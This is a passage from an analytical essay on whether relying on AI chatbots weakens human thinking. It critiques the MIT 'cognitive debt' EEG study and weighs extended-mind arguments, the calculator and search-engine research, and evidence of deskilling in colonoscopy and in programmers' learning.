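In the fourth session, the nine former chatbot users had weaker alpha and beta connectivity when they wrote without help. Kosmyna and colleagues call this "under-engagement", and it is their main evidence that reliance on a chatbot has negative effects that continue after people stop using it. The nine people who moved from unaided writing to ChatGPT remembered their work better, and their brain activity resembled that of the search engine group.

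With only nine people in the group, a recording from one person who had slept badly would make up a ninth of the average. Two thirds of the original participants did not return, and those who did may have differed from the rest, for instance by being more interested in the study.

Stanković's team also found that the paper contradicts itself about this session. According to the results section, the former chatbot users quoted their essays more accurately than the group that had just received ChatGPT, but according to the discussion, they quoted them less accurately. The abstract matches the discussion, so the error may well be in the results, but an outsider cannot tell. The inconsistency matters because the experiment's best-known finding concerns quotation.

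Unequal practice is a more serious problem. Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone, who study education at the University of South Australia, described it in *The Conversation* soon after the preprint appeared. The unaided group had already written three essays, and their brain activity changed as they became familiar with the work. The chatbot users first wrote unaided in the fourth session. Kovanovic and Marrone compared that session with the unaided group's first session and found that the former chatbot users were slightly more engaged.

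This comes close to removing the evidence for a debt. If one group of learners takes three driving lessons while another rides in taxis, and the taxi group then drives worse, it has missed some practice. To show that the taxi rides damaged their ability to drive, one would have to find that they drive worse than complete beginners. The corresponding comparison in the MIT experiment slightly favors the former chatbot users. It isn't decisive, because they were writing on a familiar topic, which may have helped them. But Kovanovic and Marrone are right that the chatbot group would have needed three unaided sessions of its own before anyone could say that it had fallen behind permanently.

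Missing practice can still be a loss for a pupil who has not yet learned the skill. But the adults in this experiment had been writing essays since school, and they missed only three twenty-minute exercises.

Because the topics were familiar, the effect of changing tools also can't be separated from the effect of having seen the question before. Stanković's team suggests adding a group that writes again on an old question with the same tool as before. Familiarity could also explain the better recall of the group that moved *to* ChatGPT, because those nine people had written the earlier essay themselves and had good reason to remember it.

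The fourth session also could not show that a debt accumulates, because everyone who switched from the chatbot had used it in three sessions. To find out whether the effect grows with use, the researchers would have had to compare people who had used the chatbot once with people who had used it ten times, testing them all without it. Peter Attia MD, a medical website, notes that brain activity in the chatbot group fell further as the sessions went on. That trend reflects how hard people worked while they had the tool. They may have been learning to use it efficiently, or they may have been bored.

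The researchers list seven limitations on their website, including the small and local sample, the use of only one chatbot, and the fact that the findings may not extend beyond educational essays, but they do not list unequal practice.

### Too many tests and too few people

Stanković's team calculates that a study of this design needs about 159 participants to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Kosmyna's team had 54. Many researchers accept an 80 per cent chance, which would require about a hundred participants on the same assumptions.

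A small sample makes it easy to miss a real effect. It also makes the effects that researchers do find look too large, because only big differences reach statistical significance, and many of those are modest differences enlarged by chance. A figure such as 55 per cent could therefore shrink considerably in a bigger study, even if the effect is real. Some of the comparisons between essay topics use just two to four essays per group, which is too few to rely on.

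The EEG analysis has the opposite problem, too many numbers. The researchers used 32 electrodes, and each may influence any of the other 31, which gives 992 possible connections in each frequency band. When there is no effect to find, the usual test gives a false positive about one time in twenty, so a thousand tests would give about fifty.

Kosmyna's team used a standard correction for this, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant. But the paper says only that the team applied it "when multiple comparisons were involved", and does not give the limit they chose. They also capped the number of analyses at a thousand without making clear how they selected them, and did not report the results of those initial analyses. Readers therefore cannot work out how many of the significant connections would remain significant under a strict correction.

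The team's term "significant connection" is also easy to misread. It means a link that was significantly stronger in one group than in another. If the unaided writers have a hundred of these and the chatbot users forty, then a hundred links were stronger in the first group and forty were stronger in the second. The counts don't measure how strong any link was in absolute terms, but a journalist could easily conclude from them that most of the brain was inactive in chatbot users.

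The paper also contains smaller errors. It reports that 55 people completed the experiment but analyses only 54, without making clear why the team excluded one. One chart has a label for people who moved from unaided writing to a search engine, but no such group existed. The discussion says that unaided writers were more satisfied with their essays, but in the data they began as the least satisfied group and never caught up with the search engine users. Stanković's team thinks this shows a tendency to emphasise whatever fits the hypothesis.

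None of these complaints shows that the main EEG result is wrong. It would be surprising if people who had a machine to write for them worked as hard as those who did not. But the complaints do mean that nobody should rely on the size of the differences, or on fine distinctions between bands and brain regions, until the researchers publish the full analysis. The complaints matter most for the fourth session, because it had a third of the participants and nearly all of the argument about lasting effects depends on it.

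### Less effort or less ability

Even if a larger and cleaner study confirmed every EEG result, the objection that *Peter Attia MD* makes would still apply. The experiment was designed to measure how much people engaged with a task, not how much they were able to engage. When a cyclist switches on an electric motor on a hill, her pulse slows, but no doctor would infer that her heart had weakened. To test for that, a doctor would want to see her climb without the motor after some months of using it, and compare her with her earlier self.

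Stanković's team also doubts that lower connectivity means lower engagement. Differences in the theta and alpha bands can also reflect shifts of attention, a change of strategy or weaker motivation. The MIT paper's own definition of engagement includes emotional involvement and persistence, which might improve when a chatbot spares people some frustration. This seems the weaker half of the criticism. When people paste in text, cannot quote it afterwards and show less coordinated brain activity, the most natural explanation is that they tried less hard.

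In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) agree with their critics on the main point, answering "No!" when asked whether the study shows that language models are making us "dumber". They also ask journalists to avoid a long list of terms, including "brain rot", "harm", "damage" and "terrifying findings". Headlines about ChatGPT making people stupid had spread quickly and went well beyond anything in the paper.

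The researchers are partly responsible for the misunderstanding. They chose a title with "debt" in it, summarised their results as consistent underperformance over four months, and attributed future losses of creativity and judgement to a condition they had observed in at most nine people. A reporter who was told to avoid "impact negatively" could reasonably object that "debt" implies a negative impact. Their website recommends TIME's coverage as free of sensational claims, though Chow wrote in TIME that the paper suggests chatbots could "harm learning", especially among younger users.

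They have a better argument, which does not need the fourth session. If a pupil learns to argue by making an effort, and a chatbot removes the effort, then lower engagement today means less learning today. We can't tell from the cyclist's slow pulse whether her heart is damaged, but we can tell that the ride did little for her fitness. The EEG results are weak, but they support the claim that the chatbot group made less effort. Whether the lost practice mattered depends on facts about learning that this experiment did not test, such as how much practice a sixteen-year-old needs and whether she gets it elsewhere.

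### The preprint since 2025

Kosmyna and Hauptmann said in 2025 that peer review had begun and could take up to two years. They released the paper early because, in their view, people were adopting chatbots too fast for research to wait. In September 2026, *PAUSE* still described it as a preprint, and the MIT Media Lab's page lists no journal. China's national preprint platform dates its record of the paper 31 December 2025, which suggests the team revised it around then. The abstract there is the same as in June, so the main claims have presumably not changed.

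Other research supports the study's least doubtful finding, that people make less effort when they have help. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025) describes an experiment in which one group of students wrote an essay with ChatGPT and another wrote it without AI. In a questionnaire afterwards, the ChatGPT group reported less mental effort and less strategic thinking. These were the students' own ratings, and nobody recorded their brain activity. There was also no later session without the tool, so the experiment does not show whether using ChatGPT harms students' thinking afterwards.

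The claim about lasting effects has become more definite as other researchers repeat it. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* says that people who gave up the chatbot underperformed "even after tool removal". *PAUSE* mentions "lingering effects" on people who later wrote unaided. Neither passage mentions that this finding comes from the eighteen people in the last session, or that the two halves of that session had had different amounts of practice. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* is more careful and gives the number. It also describes a survey of 299 science and engineering students from which Choudhuri and colleagues derive a cycle, in which delegation weakens students' ability to work alone, which leads them to delegate more. If this cycle exists, the comparison with debt is apt, because delegating again would be like borrowing to repay an earlier loan.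 But a survey taken at one time cannot show that the cycle exists, because students who were weak to begin with would also have more reason to delegate.

The Commission's own wording was more cautious, though the plural "studies" in its footnote may overstate how many there were. When Kosmyna and Hauptmann wrote their FAQ, they were still analyzing and writing up their next study, on people who program by telling an AI what they want.

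## The opposing case: delegation as ordinary tool use

Many people accept that chatbot users make less effort but see nothing wrong with it, because tools are meant to save effort. They don't think a farmer is worse off because her tractor lets her dig less than her grandmother did. In their view, people have always used things outside their heads to do part of their thinking, and a chatbot is only the latest.

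### Plato's warning about writing

Defenders of chatbots often point out that writing once drew the same complaint. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (about 370 BC), Socrates tells a story about the god Theuth, who offers writing to King Thamus of Egypt as "a recipe for memory and wisdom". Thamus answers that an inventor is a poor judge of his own invention. He predicts that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on external marks and stop practising their memory. They will also read a great deal without a teacher, and seem wise while knowing little.

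Thamus's argument that writing weakens memory resembles the Commission's argument about AI and mental agility. Yet hardly anyone now thinks that literacy made humanity stupid, and we can read his warning only because Plato wrote it down. The 2025 paper *How Humanity Has Always Feared Change* compares this fear of writing with present worries about AI.

Thamus may still have been right that writing would weaken memory. In Xenophon's *Symposium*, a guest named Niceratus says he can recite the whole *Iliad* and *Odyssey*, which few classicists could do today. If people did lose this ability, they were still better off, because books gave them far more in return. The comparison with writing therefore shows that losing an ability can be worthwhile, but not whether people will lose one this time or gain as much in return. People also tend to quote the old warnings that now look silly and leave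 out those that proved correct, such as the physiologist Yandell Henderson's warning in the 1920s that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public.

Plato's own view is more moderate than the story suggests. Earlier in the dialogue, he has Socrates say that there is "no disgrace in the mere fact of writing", only in writing badly. Socrates also complains that a reader who questions a written text always gets the same answer. A chatbot is better than a book in this respect, because a pupil who doesn't understand an explanation of war reparations can ask for a different one, with an example. But unlike a book, a chatbot can also write her essay for her.

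### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) make the most ambitious defence in *The Extended Mind*, where they deny that the mind stops at the skull. They discuss the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape by ninety degrees in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button, and players often press it just to find out whether a shape will fit. If an implant in the brain turned the shape, we would call that part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to describe the button differently just because it is outside the head.

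They then turn to Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, which is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls the address and walks there too. Most of us would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did too before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They also imagine a second Otto, physically identical to the first, who has 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. He walks to the wrong street, so the two men have different beliefs although nothing inside their heads differs.

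If this is right, Otto remembers *with* the notebook rather than handing his remembering over to it. A defender of chatbots can say the same about a person who reasons with one, in which case the Commission's word "delegating" misdescribes what that person is doing.

Clark and Chalmers do not count every tool as part of the mind. They list four features that qualify Otto's notebook, though they doubt that the fourth is necessary.

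| Condition | Otto's notebook | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Yes | Only for a heavy user |
| The information is available without difficulty | Yes | Mostly, given a phone and a connection |
| He automatically endorses what he finds there | Yes | Yes for a credulous user, no for a careful one |
| He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there for that reason | Yes | No, if the answer is new to the user |

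In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail their test for being part of a person's mind, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Smartphones have since made reliance and skill common, but trust is still a difficulty. Otto has little need to check his notebook, and doesn't, because he wrote it himself. A chatbot's answers can be wrong, so a sensible user checks the ones that matter, which means she doesn't trust it in the way the test requires. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". A chatbot comes closest to being part of a user's mind when she believes whatever it produces, which is also when she is thinking least critically.

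The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that even a notebook is too vulnerable to be part of a mind. As *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* recounts, Otto might drop it in a puddle, or an enemy might write falsehoods in it. Clark and Chalmers had already answered that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain. But surgeons rarely do, and people are easy to fool about their own notes. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment in which researchers secretly added a word to a list that participants had saved, and the participants trusted it. The company that runs a chatbot can change it overnight for every user without having to break in.

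A defender could still use a distinction drawn by Brie Gertler, a philosopher who criticises the argument. She separates its claim about processes, such as rotating a shape, from its claim about beliefs, such as Otto's. The four conditions concern beliefs, so perhaps a chatbot can be part of someone's reasoning without storing any of her beliefs. Clark and Chalmers mention a philosopher who develops her ideas as she writes. A pupil who tries out objections on a chatbot and then revises her argument is doing something similar.

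Copying an essay is different, even by their own test. If a finished essay surfaced in the pupil's mind, we wouldn't say that she had reasoned her way to it, although everything would have happened inside her head. Many users fall between copying and composing, and choose among suggestions they would not have thought of. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a separate category for such cases, between creating what one intends and extending one's mind with a tool.

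### Clark on generative AI

Clark himself applies the idea to chatbots. Transformer quotes him as writing in 2025 that the brain is "unconcerned about where and how things get done", and that people are "strangely resistant" to recognising how far they are hybrids of brain and tool. Transformer adds its own example, Google Maps. If the directions are always available and rarely wrong, a driver reaches her destination whether they come from her phone or her memory. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, Clark says he expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalised AI, provided they have "properly integrated" its information with the knowledge in their brains.

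According to *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026), Clark calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", which presumably means good habits about what to trust and when. That is sensible advice, but it fits poorly with the third condition, since Otto needs no such habits. Clark could reply that people also learn when to distrust their own memories, and that endorsement can be both quick and selective.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask in *ChatGPT, extended* whether a language model can have an extended mind of its own. They connected a GPT model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications and decided that the result did not qualify as an extended mind, because a separate app looked up the passages and the model only received them. Smart, the lead author, thinks it matters who starts the search, though not all three authors agree. A person who asks a chatbot a question would easily pass this test,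 but someone whose email program drafts her replies unasked would not.

Their remarks on Inga matter more for cognitive debt. Suppose she remembers the museum's address but uses a notebook anyway. Smart and his colleagues see no reason why her memory of the address should matter, because the notebook guides her just as Otto's guides him. By the same reasoning, nothing important changes if she later forgets the address. If we accept this, we can say that a person with her tools is as capable as ever, but we can't infer how she would manage without them. Clark and Chalmers write that removing the tool lowers a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would. That comparison ought to worry heavy users of chatbots, because they depend on a company for access to the tool.

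### Calculators and search engines

Defenders of delegation can point to research on the effects of some earlier tools. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) on calculators in schools. Hembree and Dessart covered 79 classroom studies in 1986, and Ellington covered 54 in 2003. Both found that calculators could improve pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills.

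Hembree and Dessart concluded that calculators did no apparent harm to pencil-and-paper skills when pupils used them alongside traditional teaching, so these pupils were still practising arithmetic by hand. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine, when sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. Ellington found the clearest gains when pupils could also use calculators in the test, but such tests measure the pupil and the calculator together. When calculators weren't allowed in the test, the results were mixed, though she found no harm. These findings are good evidence that pupils can keep a skill while using a tool if schools still teach the skill, but weak evidence about what happens if schools stop.

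The research on search engines is more confusing. In 2011, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported the "Google effect", in which people who expect to be able to look something up later remember it less well, though they may remember where to find it. Transformer and Adhikari both present this as an established finding. Margondai and colleagues cite it only as history, because parts of it have repeatedly failed to replicate. In 2018, for instance, the Social Sciences Replication Project reported that it had repeated one experiment from the 2011 paper, which tested whether hard trivia questions make people think of computers, and had found no such effect.

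That experiment tested a different claim, so its failure does not settle whether people forget what they have saved. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, see considerable evidence that people who can store information elsewhere while learning it are less able to recall it later, partly because they make less effort. The modest claim that people forget what they have saved is therefore probably true. A defender of delegation can accept this, because people write shopping lists so that they don't have to remember the items.

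A finding by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, which Adhikari cites, is more awkward for defenders of delegation. People who had searched the internet overrated their own knowledge, much as Thamus feared readers would.

Search engines are an imperfect guide to chatbots, which might do harm even if search engines do none. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned about a topic with either Google or an AI tool and then wrote advice for a friend without any help. Those who used AI spent less time learning and learned less, and their advice was shorter, less distinctive and less helpful. Google users had to open pages and combine what they found, while AI users got a ready-made summary.

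The largest study on the defenders' side, which Margondai and colleagues also cite, is Benge and Scullin's meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults. They found that people who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This counts against the idea that screens damage the brain. But people may also stop using computers because their minds are failing, so the finding does not show that technology protects anyone. Few of the participants can have relied on chatbots for long.

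### What becomes of the hours saved

The economic form of the argument does not depend on any view about where the mind ends. A person has limited attention, and delegating one task frees some of it for another. If she uses it on a harder task, delegation gives her more practice at difficult thinking.

Suppose a historian works 40 hours a week on a collection of Polish letters, 16 translating them and 24 working out what they show. A machine now does the translating, and she needs only 4 hours to check and correct it. If she spends the 12 hours she gains on interpretation, she does 36 hours of it instead of 24. Her Polish may get rusty, but she exercises her historical judgement more.

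In general, she gains *f* × (*t* − *c*) hours of harder work, where *t* is the time the task used to take, *c* is the time she spends checking the machine, and *f* is the share of the saved time that she puts into harder work. The favorable result assumes that *f* is 1. If she goes home early, *f* is 0, and she interprets the letters for 24 hours as before. She then has less practice in Polish but a day and a half more free time, which many people would consider a very good exchange.

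The archive may respond by giving her twice as many letters. Checking would then take 8 hours and leave 32 for interpretation. That is more than the original 24, but it has to cover two batches, so each batch would get 16 hours of thought instead of 24.

Adhikari suggests that the saving may also go into asking the chatbot more questions. Each answer brings up new theories and caveats, so the user keeps asking, feels better informed and writes nothing. The idea came from Adhikari's experience of working on a thesis. In Adhikari's mathematical model, fluent answers make people think they know more, but their actual knowledge grows only through their own effort to recall and put things together. Adhikari has not estimated any of the model's parameters, so this is a plausible hypothesis, and nobody yet knows how common the habit is.

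The argument also assumes that the person hands over the easier task and keeps the harder one. *When Thinking Is Outsourced*, a study of Chinese university students, makes this point using cognitive load theory, which holds that working memory has limited capacity. Offloading calculation or information searches may leave more of that capacity for learning, but offloading analysis and evaluation may undermine learning. A pupil who lets a chatbot format her references has more time for her argument, but if she lets it write the argument, the assignment has no harder task left for her to do.

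By next year the historian may be able to delegate her harder task, interpretation, as well. A calculator does the arithmetic and leaves the rest of the problem to the pupil, but chatbots have no such fixed limit. Margondai and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months. If the historian does hand over interpretation, the argument from freed effort holds only if she has a still harder task to do.

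### How the Commission could reply

The Commission accepts much of this. It calls technological innovations "a great resource for humanity" when people use them well (paragraph 31) and welcomes their contribution to early diagnosis and public health (paragraph 47). It also agrees with Clark that tools and their users affect each other, especially when the tools are what it calls intellectual technologies.

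The Vatican document never spells out its best reply, which would be that a tool that reasons can replace the activity through which people form their judgement. Otto looks up the museum's address in his notebook, but he decides for himself to go there. *Outsourcing cognition* draws a similar contrast between outlining software, which helps a writer develop her ideas, and a chatbot, which can produce a whole essay even if she has none.

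This is a good answer to the appeal to history. Writing, calculators and search engines all left the composing to the user, so their record cannot show that a machine that composes is harmless. The reply is also strong when applied to learners. Cash and colleagues think that people who offload practice to AI will almost certainly learn a skill less well. Users need judgement to check a chatbot's answers, as its defenders advise, and someone who has always let a machine reason for her has had little chance to develop it.

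The Commission could add that people who cannot manage without a tool have little power to refuse it, whatever its owner does with it. It already observes in paragraph 36 that individuals, and sometimes even companies and states, cannot always control the algorithms they use. In paragraph 38 it warns of profound consequences if general AI arrives where aspects of human intelligence have been "consciously weakened or abandoned". Clark and Chalmers give the point more force than the Commission does, since they suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with her person.

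The main reply is much weaker against the historian, who already has good judgement. The Commission would need evidence that her judgement will decay even though she still interprets letters every day. The research on students is also inconclusive, according to *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking*. In one randomised study, students with ChatGPT wrote essays about as good as those of students helped by a human expert, but they monitored and regulated their own work less. Other studies have found small to medium gains in higher-order thinking.

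The Commission would also have to show that people cannot form their judgement by studying reasoning they did not produce. Law students form theirs this way when they read court decisions. According to Transformer, professional Go players began to make better moves, some of them previously unseen, after watching Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo play. But a Go player cannot consult the program during a tournament, so she has to learn what it does well enough to do it herself. A pupil who is marked only on homework does not face that pressure.

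## Whether relying on AI causes a lasting loss of ability

A Go player who had come to depend on AlphaGo would discover it at her next tournament, where she would have to play without it. Most people who work with a chatbot never have to do without it, so researchers have to set up tests in which they do. Several teams have now tested doctors, programmers, lawyers and students this way, and their results do not all agree.

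### What a test of lasting loss needs

Testing for a lasting loss of ability requires people to do the task without the tool. A doctor using software may find more tumours than she ever found alone, even while her own ability to spot them declines, and the hospital's figures would show only the improvement. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research up to October 2026, therefore separates what a person can do alone from what the person and the machine can do together.

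Researchers also need a comparison group of similar people who did not use the tool. Performance can change over a few months because people gain experience, get tired or meet harder cases, and without that group researchers cannot tell how much of the change the tool caused. To show deskilling, they also need to have measured performance before people began using the tool.

A test for lasting loss also has to wait until some time after the AI is taken away. Just as a traveller may stumble when stepping off a moving walkway even though her legs are no weaker, a person who has just lost her chatbot may do worse at first because she is annoyed or still half expects help.

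This problem affects one of the largest recent sets of experiments. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 American adults worked through fifteen fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half of them could ask GPT-5 for the correct answer on the first twelve. They then lost access without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

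The researchers noticed that a flaw in the design caused part of that gap. They had dropped everyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak solvers with the AI passed this check by asking it for answers, so only those without it were dropped. In the second experiment, Liu's team screened people before the AI appeared. Among the remaining 585 people, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71 per cent against 77), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

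A gap of 6 points is still worth explaining, but adults do not forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. They probably tried less hard once they lost the AI, especially as there was no penalty for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of persistence and worry that it could build up over months of daily use. It could, but their experiment ended three problems after they removed the AI. A second test the next morning would have been cheap to run and would have shown whether the effect lasts overnight.

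### Experienced doctors in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can analyse the video and mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The system came on automatically only on some dates, so the nineteen doctors still did many examinations unaided. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

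In the roughly three months before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). At the old rate they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, so they may have missed them in about 39. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and chance alone would rarely produce it. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

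The likely mechanism is that doctors used to the AI's marks wait for them. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when they used AI.

However, other things besides the AI changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been seeing different patients, or hurrying. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking, and they did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of the patients.

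The results from the days *with* AI also raise a doubt. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower share than they had found without AI in the autumn. An earlier trial of this system had raised detection by about a fifth, so doctors with undiminished skills and similar patients should have reached about 34 per cent. Budzyń's team suggests that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit because using AI had already made the unaided doctors in them less attentive. But the figure could also be low because the winter patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time to find them.

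The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, and the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. The rate also fell most at clinics where it had started high. People who have an unusually good three months tend to have a more ordinary three months next, whatever tools they use, and the researchers acknowledge that this may account for some of the drop.

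When the study came out, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). A later survey of medical research, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study.

Other critics accept the result but dispute the word "deskilling". In a letter that the journal printed under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably spots growths, doctors practise spotting them less and attend to other things, such as inspecting the bowel's blind spots or judging which growths matter. This reasonably describes a clinic where the AI is always on, but it does little to reassure a patient who comes on a day when it is off, and van de Sande and colleagues also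 recommend regular practice without AI. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as "hypothesis-generating", which seems right.

Even if the AI caused the whole drop, the Polish study could not show that the drop lasts, because the doctors kept alternating between working with the AI and working without it. To test for lasting loss, researchers have to take the AI away and keep it away.

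Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied thirteen doctors in Norway who carried out 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers removed it. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) They used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

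The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of patients before the AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, and the difference between the first and last phases disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the patients. So using AI did not clearly make either group worse or better. The experienced doctors' figures are compatible with a moderate fall or a slight rise, but hardly with a fall as steep as the Polish estimate. Their last-phase examinations took place on average about four months after those with AI.

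Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies can be reconciled if doctors do worse on days without AI while they still use it on other days, but recover once it is permanently withdrawn. The drop in the Polish study would then be a prolonged but temporary difficulty in adjusting to work without AI.

The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and the researchers think some of them may have disliked it. Any doctors who ignored its marks were not relying on it, so removing it should not affect their performance. The trial also had no group that never used AI. The less experienced doctors perhaps should have improved over the two years they took to complete it, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen's team discusses, also found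 no decline in detection without AI, but three years of experience could have hidden one.

The colonoscopy studies make it plausible that relying on AI causes a temporary drop in ability, but doubtful that the drop lasts. A temporary drop still matters in a clinic where the AI sometimes fails.

### Longer use and fuller delegation

Colonoscopy software only points out possible growths, and the doctor still steers the camera, looks at the growth and decides what to do about it. A machine that takes over a whole task might weaken its users' skills more, particularly over several years.

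The clearest case of lost ability does not involve AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a reprint of a June 2026 Nature news article, describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is deskilling in the ordinary sense, and it is hardly surprising after ten years. The accountants had forgotten procedures, which they could presumably relearn much faster than they could acquire financial judgement.

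The best evidence on judgement comes from a preregistered three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, which Riva and colleagues summarise. (In a preregistered study, researchers publish their plan before they see the data.) AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. When the lawyers later did a task without AI, the seniors who had used it did better than the seniors who had not, while the juniors who had used it did no better or worse on average than the other juniors. Perhaps the seniors had enough experience to recognise what was good in the AI's drafts and copy it.

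A study of 5,172 customer-support agents, also in Riva's review, found a similar result. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 per cent, and they kept part of that gain when the system broke down. The assistant was trained on the best agents' conversations, so the agents using it were in effect learning their techniques.

These results are evidence against the idea that working with AI generally reduces professional skill within months, but they provide little evidence about the effects over a whole career. The lawyers also had a drafting assistant, whereas someone who lets an AI agent do the entire job will see less of how the work is done.

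### People who were still learning

The evidence is better for failure to acquire a skill, which Riva and colleagues call "never-skilling", than for deskilling. Never-skilling is also easier to study, because people can learn a small skill in an hour.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers who knew the language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half also had a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the entire solution on request. Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI to programmers and had no obvious reason to want the result they got.

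Afterwards they all took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged about 50 per cent and the others 67. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 per cent than 17. The effect size was 0.74, so the average AI user scored lower than roughly three quarters of the people who had worked alone. The AI group had not finished significantly faster, because some of them spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the chatbot.

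The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. A typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and a typical AI user ran into one. Those who ran into more errors evidently learned from fixing them. Being able to find errors matters more than knowing the library's commands, because a programmer who supervises a machine's code mainly has to notice what is wrong with it.

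The trial had only 26 people in each group, so the true effect may be a good deal smaller than the one measured. Shen and Tamkin knew of this risk, since a pilot with twenty people had produced an effect more than twice as large. They also gave the quiz straight after the tasks, so the trial shows that programmers who used the chatbot had learned less by then, but not whether the gap lasts. A programmer who let the chatbot write everything on Monday might catch up by reading the manual on Tuesday.

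This trial does not show that programmers lost an ability, because neither group knew Trio beforehand, but people have read it that way. The Nature article describes the two groups correctly, yet the subheading in Scientific American reads that AI "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers". Stefano Caselli goes further in *AI and educational responsibility* (2026), an essay for the Milan business school SDA Bocconi that connects the article with Leo XIV's encyclical. He writes that doctors and computer engineers who lose their AI perform significantly worse than before they used it. Budzyń's team reported this of the doctors, but nobody has found it in Shen and Tamkin's programmers.

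A larger experiment had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They let some students use any AI tool and barred the rest from using AI. In a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays unaided.

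The two experiments gave people different instructions and incentives. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told the students that their main task was to learn, and paid them for how well they did. Given this reason to learn, most of the students used the chatbot to explain things, and comparatively few had it do the work for them.

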